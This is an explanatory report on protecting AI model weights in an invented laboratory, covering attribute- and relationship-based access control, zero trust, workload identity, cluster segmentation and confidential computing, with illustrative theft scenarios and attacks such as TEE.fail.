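With roles, a reviewer can in principle find out who has a permission by listing the members of every role that includes it. ABAC makes this harder because it was designed to let an owner share a file without knowing in advance who will ask for it. Hu and colleagues warn that listing everyone with access to an object may require simulating a request from every known subject.

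The laboratory has 2,000 principals, counting staff and running programs. With 4 purposes, 6 destinations, 2 device states and 24 hours of the day, a complete simulation for one model involves about 2.3 million requests. Cedar's production engine took a median of 10 microseconds per request in its developers' tests. At that speed the whole simulation would take about 23 seconds, at least for a small set of rules. Collecting accurate attributes for 2,000 principals is harder than running the simulation. The simulation produces a list of conditional answers, such as "Tom, if he has an open ticket and a patched laptop", which goes out of date as soon as anyone edits a vetting record.

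Automated analysis can also check the rules themselves. Cutler and colleagues built a compiler that translates Cedar policies into logical formulas for an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. To compare two versions of a policy, the solver searches for a request that one version allows and the other refuses. In their example, a change to the rules of a to-do list application accidentally stops interns from viewing their own lists, and the analysis produces a specific intern and request as a counterexample. Encoding and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average for the example policies, fast enough to run on every edit.

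The laboratory could check in the same way whether any load can succeed with an expired vetting date. A "no" would cover every possible employee, including future hires. The check would not have stopped Tom, because the error was in the vetting date rather than the rule.

### Can the decision point itself be wrong?

A mistake in the policy engine could undo a correct policy, so Cedar's developers wrote two versions of it. The first is a simplified model in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and runs to 1,673 lines. The second is the production code, nearly ten times as long. They proved seven properties of the model:

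- A satisfied forbid rule always leads to denial.
- So does the absence of a satisfied permit rule.
- Every allowed request has a satisfied permit rule behind it.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- Evaluating only the rules relevant to a request gives the same decision as evaluating all of them.
- A policy that passes the validator never causes a type error, such as reading an attribute that doesn't exist.
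- Every evaluation finishes.

Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator. The developers then generated millions of random policies and requests, and checked that the production code gave the same answers as the model. This test and related ones, which run for six hours a day on each component, found 21 more bugs. One was in an outside package for reading internet addresses, which the team eventually replaced with its own.

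The proofs apply to Cedar's formal model, and only testing connects that model to the code that makes real decisions. Disselkoen and colleagues considered proving the production code itself correct, but judged that the tools weren't ready. As of March 2024, the developers had proved the translation used for policy analysis correct only on paper and were working on a machine-checked proof. Amazon, which uses Cedar, employed most of the people who wrote the two Cedar papers, so this account is largely the company's own. But the code is public, so anyone can rerun the proofs.

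### Permissions as relationships

Some permissions depend on a link between a particular person and a particular object. For example, a researcher may be allowed to open a checkpoint because it sits in a folder that her team can view. Expressing this with roles could take a separate role for every folder. Relationship-based access control stores the links directly. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known account of it at scale, and describes the system behind permissions in Google Drive, Photos, YouTube and hundreds of other services.

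Zanzibar stores relation tuples of the form object#relation@user, where the "user" can also be a group. Two tuples for the laboratory might be:

```
folder:run42#viewer@team:interpretability#member
team:interpretability#member@17
```

In Zanzibar, one record can make every member of the interpretability team a viewer of a folder, and another can make user 17 a member of that team. A separate configuration rule can let a folder's viewers view everything inside it. Zanzibar decides whether user 17 may open a checkpoint by following the links from the checkpoint to the folder, the team, and finally the user.

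Google reported storing more than 2 trillion tuples, copied to over 30 locations, and handling more than 10 million queries per second across 10,000 servers. In a sample week in December 2018, the median time for a typical permission check peaked at about 3 milliseconds, the 95th percentile at 11 and the 99.9th at 93. The abstract gives a 95th percentile below 10 milliseconds over three years. Availability stayed above 99.999 per cent, or less than two minutes of global downtime a quarter. These are Google's own measurements, but they are strong evidence that central permission checks are fast enough for a laboratory with 600 staff.

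With so many copies of the permissions, some are always slightly out of date. Pang and colleagues call the resulting danger the "new enemy" problem. Suppose an administrator removes Tom from the folder's viewers, and a training job then saves a new checkpoint there. A server with an old copy of the permissions could let Tom open the checkpoint, even though it was saved after he lost access.

Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a zookie, which encodes a time. When the job saves the checkpoint, its software requests a zookie and stores it with the file. Every later check on that file includes the zookie, and Zanzibar must answer from permissions at least as recent as the zookie's time. Tom's removal came before that time, so the check takes it into account. A server can use any nearby copy of the permissions that is recent enough. Checks with zookies more than ten seconds old, which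 a local copy can usually answer, were about a hundred times as common as the rest.

The guarantee doesn't make every revocation immediate. Unless the software asks for fresher data, Tom may still be able to open an older checkpoint for a short time, because its zookie doesn't require permissions recent enough to include his removal. Zanzibar also can't account for a withdrawal of vetting that is recorded only in the security team's database.

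Relationships make it easier for a reviewer to find out who has access to an object. Zanzibar's Expand request follows all the indirect links and returns those users and groups. Google's services made up to 760,000 of these requests per second in the sample week, partly to build search indexes that respect permissions. Device state and time of day fit the scheme less naturally, since a tuple records a standing link between a user and an object.

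### Roles as the outer limit

Attributes work better than roles when the decision to grant access can change from one request to the next, or depends on matching a person to a resource. Because roles are better when somebody needs to count the people with access, many organisations use both, with a role to set the outer limit and attributes to narrow it. The worked policy does this. Its first line limits access to the 15 inference engineers, and each later condition can only narrow it further.

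That limit holds only as long as nobody adds another permit rule. The laboratory can make it firm with a prohibition.

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"load", resource in Store::"weights")
unless { principal in Role::"weight-readers" };
```

The group "weight-readers" contains the inference engineers and the identities of the training and serving jobs. Membership grants no permissions, but a rule forbids any principal outside the group from loading a model, whatever permits other teams write later. The rule doesn't depend on attributes, so a blank record can't disable it. To check RAND's SL3 limit of 20 people able to copy the weights, a reviewer can count the group's human members. If there are 15, at most 15 people have direct permission to load a model. Indirect paths, such as starting a job that loads it, still need the separate search described earlier.

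ABAC costs more to build and maintain than simpler systems, and Hu and colleagues expect that some people with urgent work will unexpectedly be denied access during the switch. They recommend starting with objects that are well defined, controlled and documented. Centrally stored weight files fit that description better than most things in an AI laboratory. Research notes and source code don't fit it, because hundreds of people use them in ways that nobody has written down as rules.

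## What does zero trust change inside an AI cluster?

Rules about roles and attributes protect a weight file only if every request for it reaches a decision point. Many internal systems have no decision point and accept requests from any machine on the organisation's own network, relying on a firewall to keep strangers out. The flaw in this design, according to *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014), is that an attacker who gets past the firewall can reach the internal network fairly easily. Google responded by removing the need for a privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet.

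This approach is now called zero trust. The system must authenticate and authorise every request on current evidence, even if the request comes from inside the building.

### From a stolen laptop session to the checkpoint store

Suppose the laboratory's main weight store follows the rules described so far, but its checkpoint store, which holds 20 nearly finished models, is older and relies on the firewall. A researcher named Lena logs in to the virtual private network (VPN) from home, which puts her laptop on the internal network. She then installs a fake software update, and the malware in it copies her session token, the string of characters that keeps her logged in.

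The attacker sends the token from his own computer, and the VPN lets him in. He doesn't need Lena's security key, because the token represents a completed login. He scans the network and finds a dashboard of training jobs with no login page, since its developers assumed only colleagues could reach it. The dashboard links to a setup script, which contains the password of a shared debugging machine inside the cluster. From that machine he connects to the checkpoint store, which serves files to any address in the cluster, and starts copying files.

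Lena never had permission to read the weights, but the attacker got them because the store checked the address a request came from and not who sent it. Security engineers call moving from one system to the next in this way lateral movement. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST guide (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), compares this kind of network to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted equally. It calls such an area an implicit trust zone and recommends making it as small as possible, with checks close to each resource.

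Under zero trust, the dashboard, the debugging machine and the checkpoint store each authenticate both Lena and her laptop. The stolen token isn't enough if the laptop must also prove that it holds a private key stored in its security chip. The attacker could get round this by controlling her laptop remotely, but he could then do only what Lena can do, which includes viewing the dashboard but not accessing the checkpoint store.

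That is a large improvement, but Rose and colleagues expect attackers to concentrate on accounts that already have access to what they want, which here means the accounts of the 15 inference engineers.

### Seven tenets and three components

The guide sets out seven tenets, which its authors call an ideal that few organisations may reach in full.

| Tenet | Example in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| All data sources and computing services count as resources | The job dashboard needs protection as well as the weight files |
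| Secure all communication, wherever it takes place | Two servers in the same rack encrypt their traffic |
| Grant access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege needed | Permission to read one checkpoint doesn't open the next |
| Decide by a dynamic policy | Access depends on job, device state and time |
| Monitor the condition of every device | A laptop without a critical patch loses access until someone fixes it |
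| Authenticate and authorise before access, and keep re-evaluating | The storage server can cut off a download halfway |
| Collect data about devices, traffic and requests, and use it to improve security | A run of wrongly refused requests leads the security team to a bad rule |

The guide is ambiguous about how often to check a requester, which matters a great deal inside an AI cluster. Its definition of zero trust refers to "per-request" decisions, but its third tenet grants access per session and allows the requester's last evaluation to have been only "sometime recently".

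Rose and colleagues split the decision point into a policy engine and a policy administrator. The engine decides whether to allow a request. If the engine approves, the administrator creates a credential for the session and tells the enforcement point to open the connection. If circumstances change, the engine can revoke its approval, and the administrator has the connection closed. These instructions travel on a control plane, separate from the data plane that carries the files.

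Much of this is attribute-based access control under another name. Zero trust also requires that every resource sit behind an enforcement point and that an access decision can be changed after a transfer begins. For example, if the security team withdraws Tom's vetting ten minutes into the download described in the previous section, the storage server should stop sending, provided the change reaches the policy engine in time.

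### BeyondCorp for people, BeyondProd for programs

Google built its version of zero trust for employees first. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory that combined more than 15 sources of data about the company's devices and took in about three million changes a day. A program used these records to assign each device a trust tier, and each application required a minimum tier. A laptop missing minor patches might drop to a middle tier and lose access to some applications, while one missing a critical patch might reach only the services needed to repair it. Devices in higher tiers had shorter-lived credentials, and their users had to prove more often that they were present.

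Google's gateways usually enforced a change in a device's state within a second. Each device had a certificate as a persistent identifier. If someone installed the certificate on another machine, the system detected that the other identifiers didn't match and lowered the trust tier.

BeyondProd, described in InfoQ's *Google Publishes Its BeyondProd Cloud-Native Security Model* (2019), applies the same reasoning to programs. At Google, software starts and stops constantly on shared machines, so a network address is weak evidence of which program is using it. According to Google Cloud, trust in a service depends instead on its identity, the origin of its code and the hardware it runs on.

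When a user asks for her data, a front-end program passes the request to a storage service along with a short-lived ticket that identifies her. The storage service checks that the front end has a valid certificate and permission to call it, that the ticket is valid, and that the user named in the ticket may see the data. An intruder who takes over the front end can't read everyone's files just by asking for them, because he also needs each user's ticket.

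Google still has a perimeter, where a separate system receives connections from the internet and absorbs attacks that try to overwhelm the network with traffic. *BeyondProd*, Google Cloud's original announcement, said the perimeter still needed protection but was no longer enough.

### A training job resumes from a checkpoint

The same ideas apply to a training job that needs to reload a checkpoint after a crash. Suppose the job, run 42, uses 1,000 machines, each with eight accelerators (the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI). The job needs a workload identity, a cryptographic identity issued to a running program, so that nobody has to store a password in its code. SPIRE, an open-source system that issues such identities, handles steps 2 and 3 below, as SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains. The laboratory would add the other steps.

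1. **The code passes review.** A second engineer approves the training code, and a trusted build system packages and signs it. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, refuses any package without that signature. Google makes a similar check before it deploys software.
2. **Each machine identifies itself.** A small program called an agent sends the SPIRE server evidence of which machine it is running on, such as a document from the cloud provider or proof of a key in a security chip. The server verifies the evidence and gives the agent an identity.
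3. **The program identifies itself.** The training program asks the agent for an identity. The agent asks the operating system which process is calling, and compares details such as its user account and file path with those an administrator registered for run 42. If they match, the agent hands over a certificate and a private key.
4. **The job and the storage server authenticate each other.** Each presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The job has to check the server too, because an impostor could send it sabotaged weights or collect the new checkpoints it saves.
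5. **The storage service authorises one checkpoint.** The policy engine checks the job's identity, the researcher on whose behalf it runs and the condition of the machines. It approves a credential that permits reading checkpoint 19 and nothing else, for 15 minutes.
6. **The job loses access.** The job can renew the credential while it still needs the file. When the job ends, the laboratory removes its registration, and the last credential expires within 15 minutes. If a machine fails a health check earlier, the policy administrator tells the storage server to close that machine's connection at once.

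Step 3 is weaker than it looks because SPIRE gives the same identity to every program that has the properties an administrator chose. If the administrator registered only a Kubernetes service account, anyone who can start jobs under that account gets the training identity, which reopens the researchers' indirect path to the weights. The review in step 1 closes this gap, provided the scheduler offers no other way to start jobs under the account.

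The SPIRE agent on each machine caches the certificates for its programs, so an intruder with full control of a machine could probably impersonate any program registered to run there. SPIRE limits the damage by sending each agent only the entries for its own machine.

### Ninety days against fifteen minutes

Before it had workload identities, the laboratory might have given the training job an access key that an administrator replaced every 90 days. Such keys tend to end up in scripts, backups and old code. The table compares the theft of such a key with the theft of the new credential, assuming the thief has a 10-gigabit connection.

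| | 90-day key | 15-minute credential |
|---|---|---|
| What it opens | all 20 checkpoints | one checkpoint |
| Average time left when stolen | 45 days | 7.5 minutes |
| Most the thief can copy in its full life | all 40 terabytes, in about 9 hours | 1.1 terabytes |
| Found in a month-old backup | works for up to 60 more days | useless |

The last row is the main reason to prefer short-lived keys. CNCF, the open-source foundation that hosts SPIFFE and SPIRE, makes the same argument in its *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*. A thief can use a program's stolen key to impersonate it only until the key expires.

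The third row is less comforting, because in 15 minutes the thief could copy more than half of the 2-terabyte model. Connections inside a data centre are often faster, and at 100 gigabits per second, copying the whole model would take under three minutes. Limiting what each credential opens does more to protect the weights. If run 42 divides the model evenly among its 1,000 machines, each needs only 2 gigabytes. The laboratory could issue a separate credential for each share, so that someone who stole one could copy only a thousandth of the model.

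Short credential lifetimes also don't stop an intruder who is still on the machine, since he can request a new credential whenever the old one expires. A thief who intercepts a token in transit can replay it until it expires, so SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible, because using one requires a private key that never crosses the network. If the storage server checks the credential only when a transfer starts, a 27-minute download that begins in the credential's fourteenth minute will finish long after the credential expires.

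### Segmentation

Identity checks work better when most machines can't contact the checkpoint store at all. Segmentation divides a network into parts and restricts the traffic between them. In micro-segmentation, a gateway protects each resource or small group of resources and admits each request only if the policy engine approves it. Software on each machine can do the same job. At the laboratory, office laptops would have no route to the checkpoint store, and the shared debugging machine could reach only the research cluster.

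Some older systems can't communicate with a gateway of their own, so the organisation puts one gateway in front of the group. Rose and colleagues warn that this may not protect each resource individually, and that people may see systems they have no right to use. They also consider simple firewalls with fixed rules a very poor choice for micro-segmentation, because administrators would struggle to keep up with changes.

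Mistakes in segmentation stop people working, so Google tested its rules before enforcing them. Osborn and colleagues recorded data about real network traffic and ran the proposed policy against it to see what would break. Among other things, they found services still running that Google thought it had shut down. An AI laboratory that did this would probably find some forgotten checkpoints.

### Why accelerators don't check every message

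Segmentation in an AI cluster has to stop at the training job, because checking every packet between its accelerators would take too much computing power. The 8,000 accelerators in run 42 each hold part of the work and must constantly exchange results. If each has a 400-gigabit connection, which carries 50 gigabytes per second, then one connection carries about 12 million 4-kilobyte packets a second. Google's Zanzibar used 10,000 servers to handle a comparable number of permission checks per second. At 10 microseconds per decision, the median for Amazon's Cedar engine, checking every packet would occupy about 120 processor cores for each accelerator.

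Checking larger messages would require fewer decisions, but clusters often have no good place to make them. Clusters commonly use remote direct memory access, in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor or operating system. This makes transfers fast, but it also means that the software that would normally consult a policy engine never runs. The receiving card usually checks only a number that the two sides exchanged when they connected.

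In most large training runs, every accelerator waits for the slowest before starting the next step, so denying access to one machine can halt a job running on 1,000. If each machine had to renew its membership of the job every 15 minutes, the cluster would make 96,000 renewals a day. If one in 100,000 renewals failed, the run would stop about once a day, unless the machines renewed early enough to try again.

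So the laboratory puts the checks around the job instead:

- The scheduler verifies the code before it starts.
- Each machine proves its identity, and ideally the state of its software, before it joins.
- The storage server checks every request to read or write a checkpoint.
- Switches keep run 42's traffic apart from other jobs.
- A gateway controls what leaves the cluster.

Hardware can provide some protection inside the job. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), calls for accelerators to authenticate each other without relying on the host machines before they exchange data, and to encrypt everything they send between chips. These measures protect against cable taps and rogue devices. They establish trust once and then protect the traffic, so they don't check whether each message is appropriate. According to the draft, such hardware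 features take years to develop, and current commercial accelerators don't fully meet its requirements.

Inside an AI cluster, zero trust mostly means a check for each job and each file. The job remains an implicit trust zone of 1,000 machines, and malicious code inside it can read whatever the job can read. Security therefore depends heavily on the initial code review.

### How good is the evidence?

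Independent evidence that zero trust reduces breaches is thin. The best-known accounts come from Google, which built the systems it describes. Osborn and colleagues report that better device records led to a larger share of machines having the latest security patches, which is useful but indirect evidence. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes example systems built with 24 outside collaborators. These examples show that an organisation can build zero trust, but not that attackers succeed less often against it.

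There is even less evidence about zero trust for AI systems. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, criticizes NIST's 2020 guide for omitting model files and the origin of training data. It proposes separate checks for data, models, pipelines and the service that answers users, but supports the design with a hypothetical scenario rather than measurements.

A store that requires an identity will refuse a caller who can't provide one, so the attack through Lena's VPN session would have failed there. It's hard to know how often attackers would find another route. In 2020, Rose and colleagues listed attackers' response to zero trust among the gaps in knowledge. Comparing companies would not easily answer the question, because organisations that adopt zero trust tend to improve other defences at the same time, and some thefts go unnoticed.

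The laboratory could at least test its own network by giving a red team logged-in sessions on 20 randomly chosen laptops and counting how many lead to a checkpoint, before and after the move to zero trust. This wouldn't show how well a foreign intelligence agency would do, but a fall from 14 laptops to 1 would be good evidence that checkpoints had become harder to reach.

### The policy engine as a target

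Zero trust concentrates control over access in a few systems. An administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules can grant access to anything behind it, maliciously or by mistake. A compromised policy administrator could open connections that the engine never approved. Even read access to the policies is valuable because, as Rose and colleagues point out, they show which accounts are most worth stealing.

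The system that issues workload identities is just as sensitive. One SPIRE server signs every identity in its trust domain, the set of machines and programs that accept its signature. As in the attack on Outlook, a thief with the server's signing key could forge credentials, including a certificate for run 42.

The laboratory should therefore protect these systems at least as well as the weights. It can keep the signing key in tamper-resistant hardware, use separate trust domains for research and production, and require two people to approve a change to the rules. It should also count everyone who administers the policy engine or the identity server among the people with a path to the weights.

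### Outages and emergency access

If the policy engine goes down, resources behind it may become unreachable to everyone. Rose and colleagues list traffic-flooding attacks and accidents at the engine's cloud provider as possible causes, and recommend running copies in several places. Copies don't help when the data is wrong, and Osborn and colleagues found that typing errors, missing information and parts swapped during repairs could all cause Google's devices to lose access. As exceptions accumulated, it also became harder to explain to employees why the system had refused them access.

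Short-lived credentials make identity server outages worse. If jobs renew a 15-minute credential halfway through its life, they can keep working for 7.5 to 15 minutes after the server fails, depending on when they last renewed it. With a four-hour credential they could keep working for at least two hours, but a thief could also use a stolen credential for at least that long. The laboratory might use four-hour credentials for reading training data and 15-minute ones for checkpoints. Servers that answer customers can keep working through an outage if they already have the weights in memory and don't need a fresh approval for each answer.

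A failure of the policy engine can also lock out the engineers who repair it, if they need its permission to log in. The usual solution is emergency or "break glass" access. In some of the systems RAND heard about, this access covers every encryption key, which makes it the easiest way to steal a model.

A safer design gives the emergency account only the access it needs to end the emergency. At the laboratory, it could restart the policy engine and restore its last working rules, but not read or decrypt weights. Using it would take two hardware keys from separate safes, held by different people, and would alert the whole security team. The permission would expire after a few hours. Google used a related safeguard for ordinary exceptions to its rules. Its software enforced a named owner and an expiry date for each exception. The laboratory should also rehearse the procedure, since an emergency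 key nobody has tried for two years may not work.

Two-person approval can be dangerous when speed matters. In its text on dual authorization, reproduced in the SL5 draft, NIST tells organisations to consider that risk where safety requires an immediate response. The laboratory can allow any one member of the security team to cut off access or stop a job, and require two to restore access or restart the job.

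### Zero trust inside an air gap

The SL5 draft seems to take the opposite approach to BeyondCorp. Google removed its privileged network, while Thiergart and colleagues would build one and air-gap it, meaning that it would have no connection to any outside network. It could still cover several sites, joined by encrypted links.

The two approaches fit together because the draft also requires checks inside the network. The weights sit in further isolated enclaves, where accelerators must authenticate, only signed code may run, and critical operations need two people. Being on the network is therefore necessary for access but not sufficient, which is compatible with the second NIST tenet. The air gap would stop Lena's attacker at the start, since no VPN leads in. The checks inside address threats from employees, compromised suppliers and malicious code carried across the gap.

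An air gap makes a system much less convenient to use. Rose and colleagues consider cutting off all network access to a resource too restrictive in most cases, because it can prevent people from doing their work. Thiergart and colleagues want an air gap only to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Their main example is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more for internal work than for sale. They aim to let laboratories prepare by 2028 or 2029, so that a laboratory can then switch to this level of security within six months of deciding to.

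The invented laboratory could use zero trust everywhere and add an air gap around an unreleased model that only its own staff and systems use. It can't air-gap the copies that answer customers over the internet, so their protection depends on the checks around each server and on limits to what the connection can carry.

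## How can a model run on machines whose operators must not read its weights?

Suppose the laboratory rents servers from its cloud partner to answer customers. It encrypts the weight files on disk and on the network, and the partner's operators have no permission to read them. But the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model. After that, anyone who controls the server's operating system can copy them from memory, even if the access policy forbids it.

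Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judges it too immature for the scale and speed that AI needs. The paper describes a more practical approach called confidential computing, in which hardware isolates part of a machine from the rest. This isolated part, called a trusted execution environment, is usually a whole virtual machine in current servers. The processor encrypts the environment's memory with keys the operators never hold and disables debugging tools that could reveal the contents.

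Even if operators can't read a protected environment's memory, an operator could start such an environment, run a program in it that saves the weights to disk, and ask the laboratory for the decryption key. The laboratory therefore needs to know what software a machine is running before it releases the key.

### From power-on to decryption key

A machine proves what it is running through attestation, which links the key to a particular chip and a particular program.

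1. **Root of trust.** The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key. Every later step assumes that this secret has stayed secret.
2. **Measured start-up.** As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. Changing one character of a program changes its hash.
3. **A signed report.** The laboratory's key service sends the machine a random number as a challenge. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the random number and a public key just created inside the protected environment. Without a fresh random number, an operator could resend last week's report, from when the machine was running the right software.
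4. **Verification.** The key service checks the signature, the random number, and whether the hashes are on its list of approved software.
5. **Key release.** The service encrypts the decryption key so that only this protected environment can open it. The weights arrive encrypted, and the environment decrypts them in its own memory.

### An access decision about a machine

This is attribute-based access control in which the subject is a machine and the most important attribute is its software. In Cedar, the laboratory's rule might look like this.

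```
permit (
  principal in Fleet::"partner-inference",
  action == Action::"release-key",
  resource == Key::"production-weights"
)
when {
  context.report.genuine &&                  // signature checked
  context.report.challenge == context.challenge &&
  resource.approvedSoftware.contains(context.report.software) &&
  resource.approvedFirmware.contains(context.report.gpuFirmware) &&
  !context.report.debugMode
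};
```

Viktor, an administrator at the cloud partner, adds a line to the inference program that copies the weights to his own disk. The modified program has a different hash, so the key service refuses to give it the key. Ordinary workload identity might not have stopped him, because it relies on the operating system, which Viktor controls, to identify the program requesting the key.

He then tries last year's version of the program, which has a known security flaw. The laboratory approved that version, and if nobody has since removed it from the list, he gets the key. Approved versions accumulate like old role memberships, so the laboratory has to remove those it no longer trusts. Removing a version's hash doesn't take the key back from machines that already have it, so the laboratory must also restart them or make them renew their approval regularly.

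Most of the partner's administrators can no longer reach the weights, but anyone who can edit the approved list still can. Attestation shows which program is running but not whether it is safe, so the inference program needs the same review as the training code.

### NVIDIA's design for other people's data centres

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* applies these steps to models that run on a customer's own machines. The design assumes that none of the parties trust each other. The model's owner fears that the operator will copy the weights, the operator fears that the model's software contains malicious code, and the customer fears that either of them will read its data.

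Each program runs in its own small protected virtual machine. When the program needs the decryption key, an agent inside collects evidence from the processor and the GPU and sends it to a key broker outside. The broker passes the evidence to an attestation service, which compares it with known good values and may consult NVIDIA or Intel about their hardware. If the evidence matches, the broker issues a token, which the agent exchanges for the key.

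The GPU also has to join the protected environment. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the GPU can't read the processor's protected memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU reads it there and decrypts it internally. The two chips agree on a new session key each time the environment starts, and no program may run on the GPU until attestation succeeds.

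When eight GPUs work together, the older Hopper generation leaves the traffic between them unencrypted, while the newer Blackwell generation encrypts it. Both generations disable the counters that engineers use to find out why a program is slow, because the counters could reveal what the program is doing. A development mode turns the counters back on, but under the laboratory's rule no machine in that mode can receive the production key, which makes some faults harder to diagnose.

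NVIDIA states that the design does not protect against several risks. An operator can still switch the machine off, a flaw in the approved program can still leak the weights, and programs must secure their own network connections.

The design also requires the laboratory to trust NVIDIA, and outsiders can check only part of NVIDIA's work. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how the system works from scattered documents. Only one component, the kernel module, was open source, and for some of the others the paper offers only informed guesses. The security problems it identifies were reported to NVIDIA.

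### Services that already use attestation

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server's attested software appears in a public log, which Apple can add to but not rewrite. Apple designed the servers without remote login for administrators. The phone does the same job as the laboratory's key service, but it protects the user's request rather than the weights.

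The same environment can protect both the weights and users' requests. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if the weights are decrypted only inside it, a thief has to break the protections that guard users' requests. The post gives about a 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI cloud services by mid-2027. Anthropic has named the security of model weights as one of its two main reasons for adopting confidential inference.

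Cohere's *Security Model* lists the risks that remain in Model Vault Encrypted, a service of this kind. They include timing and other signals that leak from the hardware, attacks by someone with deep physical access to the chips, and patterns in the size and timing of requests. The operator can also stop the service.

### What the protection costs

The most detailed measurements come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same work on the same machine with protection on and off. The last column of the table below converts their results into the number of extra machines a fleet of 100 would need to make up for the slowdown.

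| Work on B200 GPUs | Measured cost | Extra machines per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering on one GPU, tuned software | under 1% less output | about 1 |
| Answering on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% less output | 52–64 |
| Answering on four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% less output | about 2 |
| Answering on eight GPUs, long answers | about 3% less output | 3 |
| Answering on eight GPUs, short answers | 14% less output | 17 |
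| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 11–13% more time | 11–13 |

The slowdown comes from communication, since the GPUs calculate almost as fast as before. Each instruction from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel. In one test with standard software, each step needed about 185 instructions, and their delays added 2.3 milliseconds to the 4.5 the step otherwise took. Software that bundles the instructions can avoid most of this delay.

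Encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, and it reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent. Short answers are slowed most because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while they process the prompt, and a long answer spreads that delay over more words.

Both authors work at Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds. Other results broadly agree with theirs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found a loss of 4 to 8 per cent on the older H100, which shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. A laboratory that tunes its software can therefore expect to lose a few per cent when it answers customers, unless most of the answers are short.

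The model's size is a bigger obstacle. A protected virtual machine can use at most eight B200s, each with 183 gigabytes of usable memory, for a total of 1,464 gigabytes. The laboratory's 2-terabyte model doesn't fit. Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two would shrink it to 1 terabyte, which does fit, but the model's quality might drop.

Otherwise, the laboratory would have to split the model between machines. Protected mode blocks remote direct memory access between GPUs in different machines, so the data has to pass through both machines' CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows the work. The slowdown could be severe for run 42, which trains on 1,000 machines.

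Newer hardware may help. NVIDIA, which sells the Vera Rubin NVL72, claims in *Confidential AI Solutions* that the system protects a whole rack at nearly full speed. For now, confidential computing suits the copies of the model that serve customers better than the training cluster.

### Physical attacks

Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from NVIDIA's threat model but include basic ones. One of their goals is to prevent a device inserted between a processor and its memory from leaking data.

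In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published *TEE.fail*, an attack of that kind. They placed a small device between a memory chip and its slot and recorded the encrypted traffic. According to SecurityWeek, they could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, including keys used to sign attestation reports. They could also use the stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection, because it relies on the processor's environment.

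An attacker with a stolen signing key can forge a report that an unprotected machine is running approved software. A key service that accepts the report will send the attacker the decryption key. The forged report passes every check in the laboratory's rule, because the checks only work if the chip's secret is still secret.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. These requirements are serious obstacles for an outside hacker, but a dishonest data centre operator already meets them, and the operator is the person confidential computing is supposed to exclude. The equipment is cheap, and neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

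Confidential computing still greatly reduces the number of people the laboratory has to trust. If 300 of the partner's employees can log in to the servers remotely but only 20 can touch them, the other 280 can't carry out this attack on their own. The laboratory could also list the individual processors in guarded buildings and release the decryption key only to those, so a signing key extracted from a machine bought elsewhere would be useless. Neither measure would stop a technician inside a guarded building, so the laboratory also needs cameras, locked racks and a rule against working alone.

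RAND recommends confidential computing at SL4 and SL5, but only in environments that resist physical attack, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain. *TEE.fail* is strong evidence that the protected environments in current server processors don't resist such attacks.

### What accelerators still lack

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to load weights into an accelerator that supports confidential computing. In the first, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key, and the processor passes along the encrypted weights without being able to read them. In the second, the processor decrypts the weights in its own protected environment and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so the weights are exposed if either the processor's or the accelerator's environment fails.

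The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for accelerators that don't depend on the processor. The accelerator would control its own memory and shut the processor out before decrypting anything, and the processor could not override it even with full administrator rights. Blackwell still depends on the processor's protected environment to isolate memory and check code. The draft also calls for tamper protection around the computing cores, where the weights have to be unencrypted.

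Even if every program on the accelerator were signed, another gap would remain. An accelerator runs a series of small operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers or moving a block of memory, and the processor sets their order. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which someone who controls the processor combines authorised operations to leak the weights. For example, one operation might move part of the weights to where answers normally go, and another might send that part out as if it were an answer. This resembles the researcher's indirect path to the weights through a training job.

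The draft suggests two possible defences. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't rely on trusting the processor and has the accelerator's firmware check that operations arrive in an approved order. Alternatively, developers could merge many small operations into a few large ones, called fused kernels, and verify that no kernel or combination of kernels can leak the weights. This doesn't require the chip maker's help but could be much more work for the developer.

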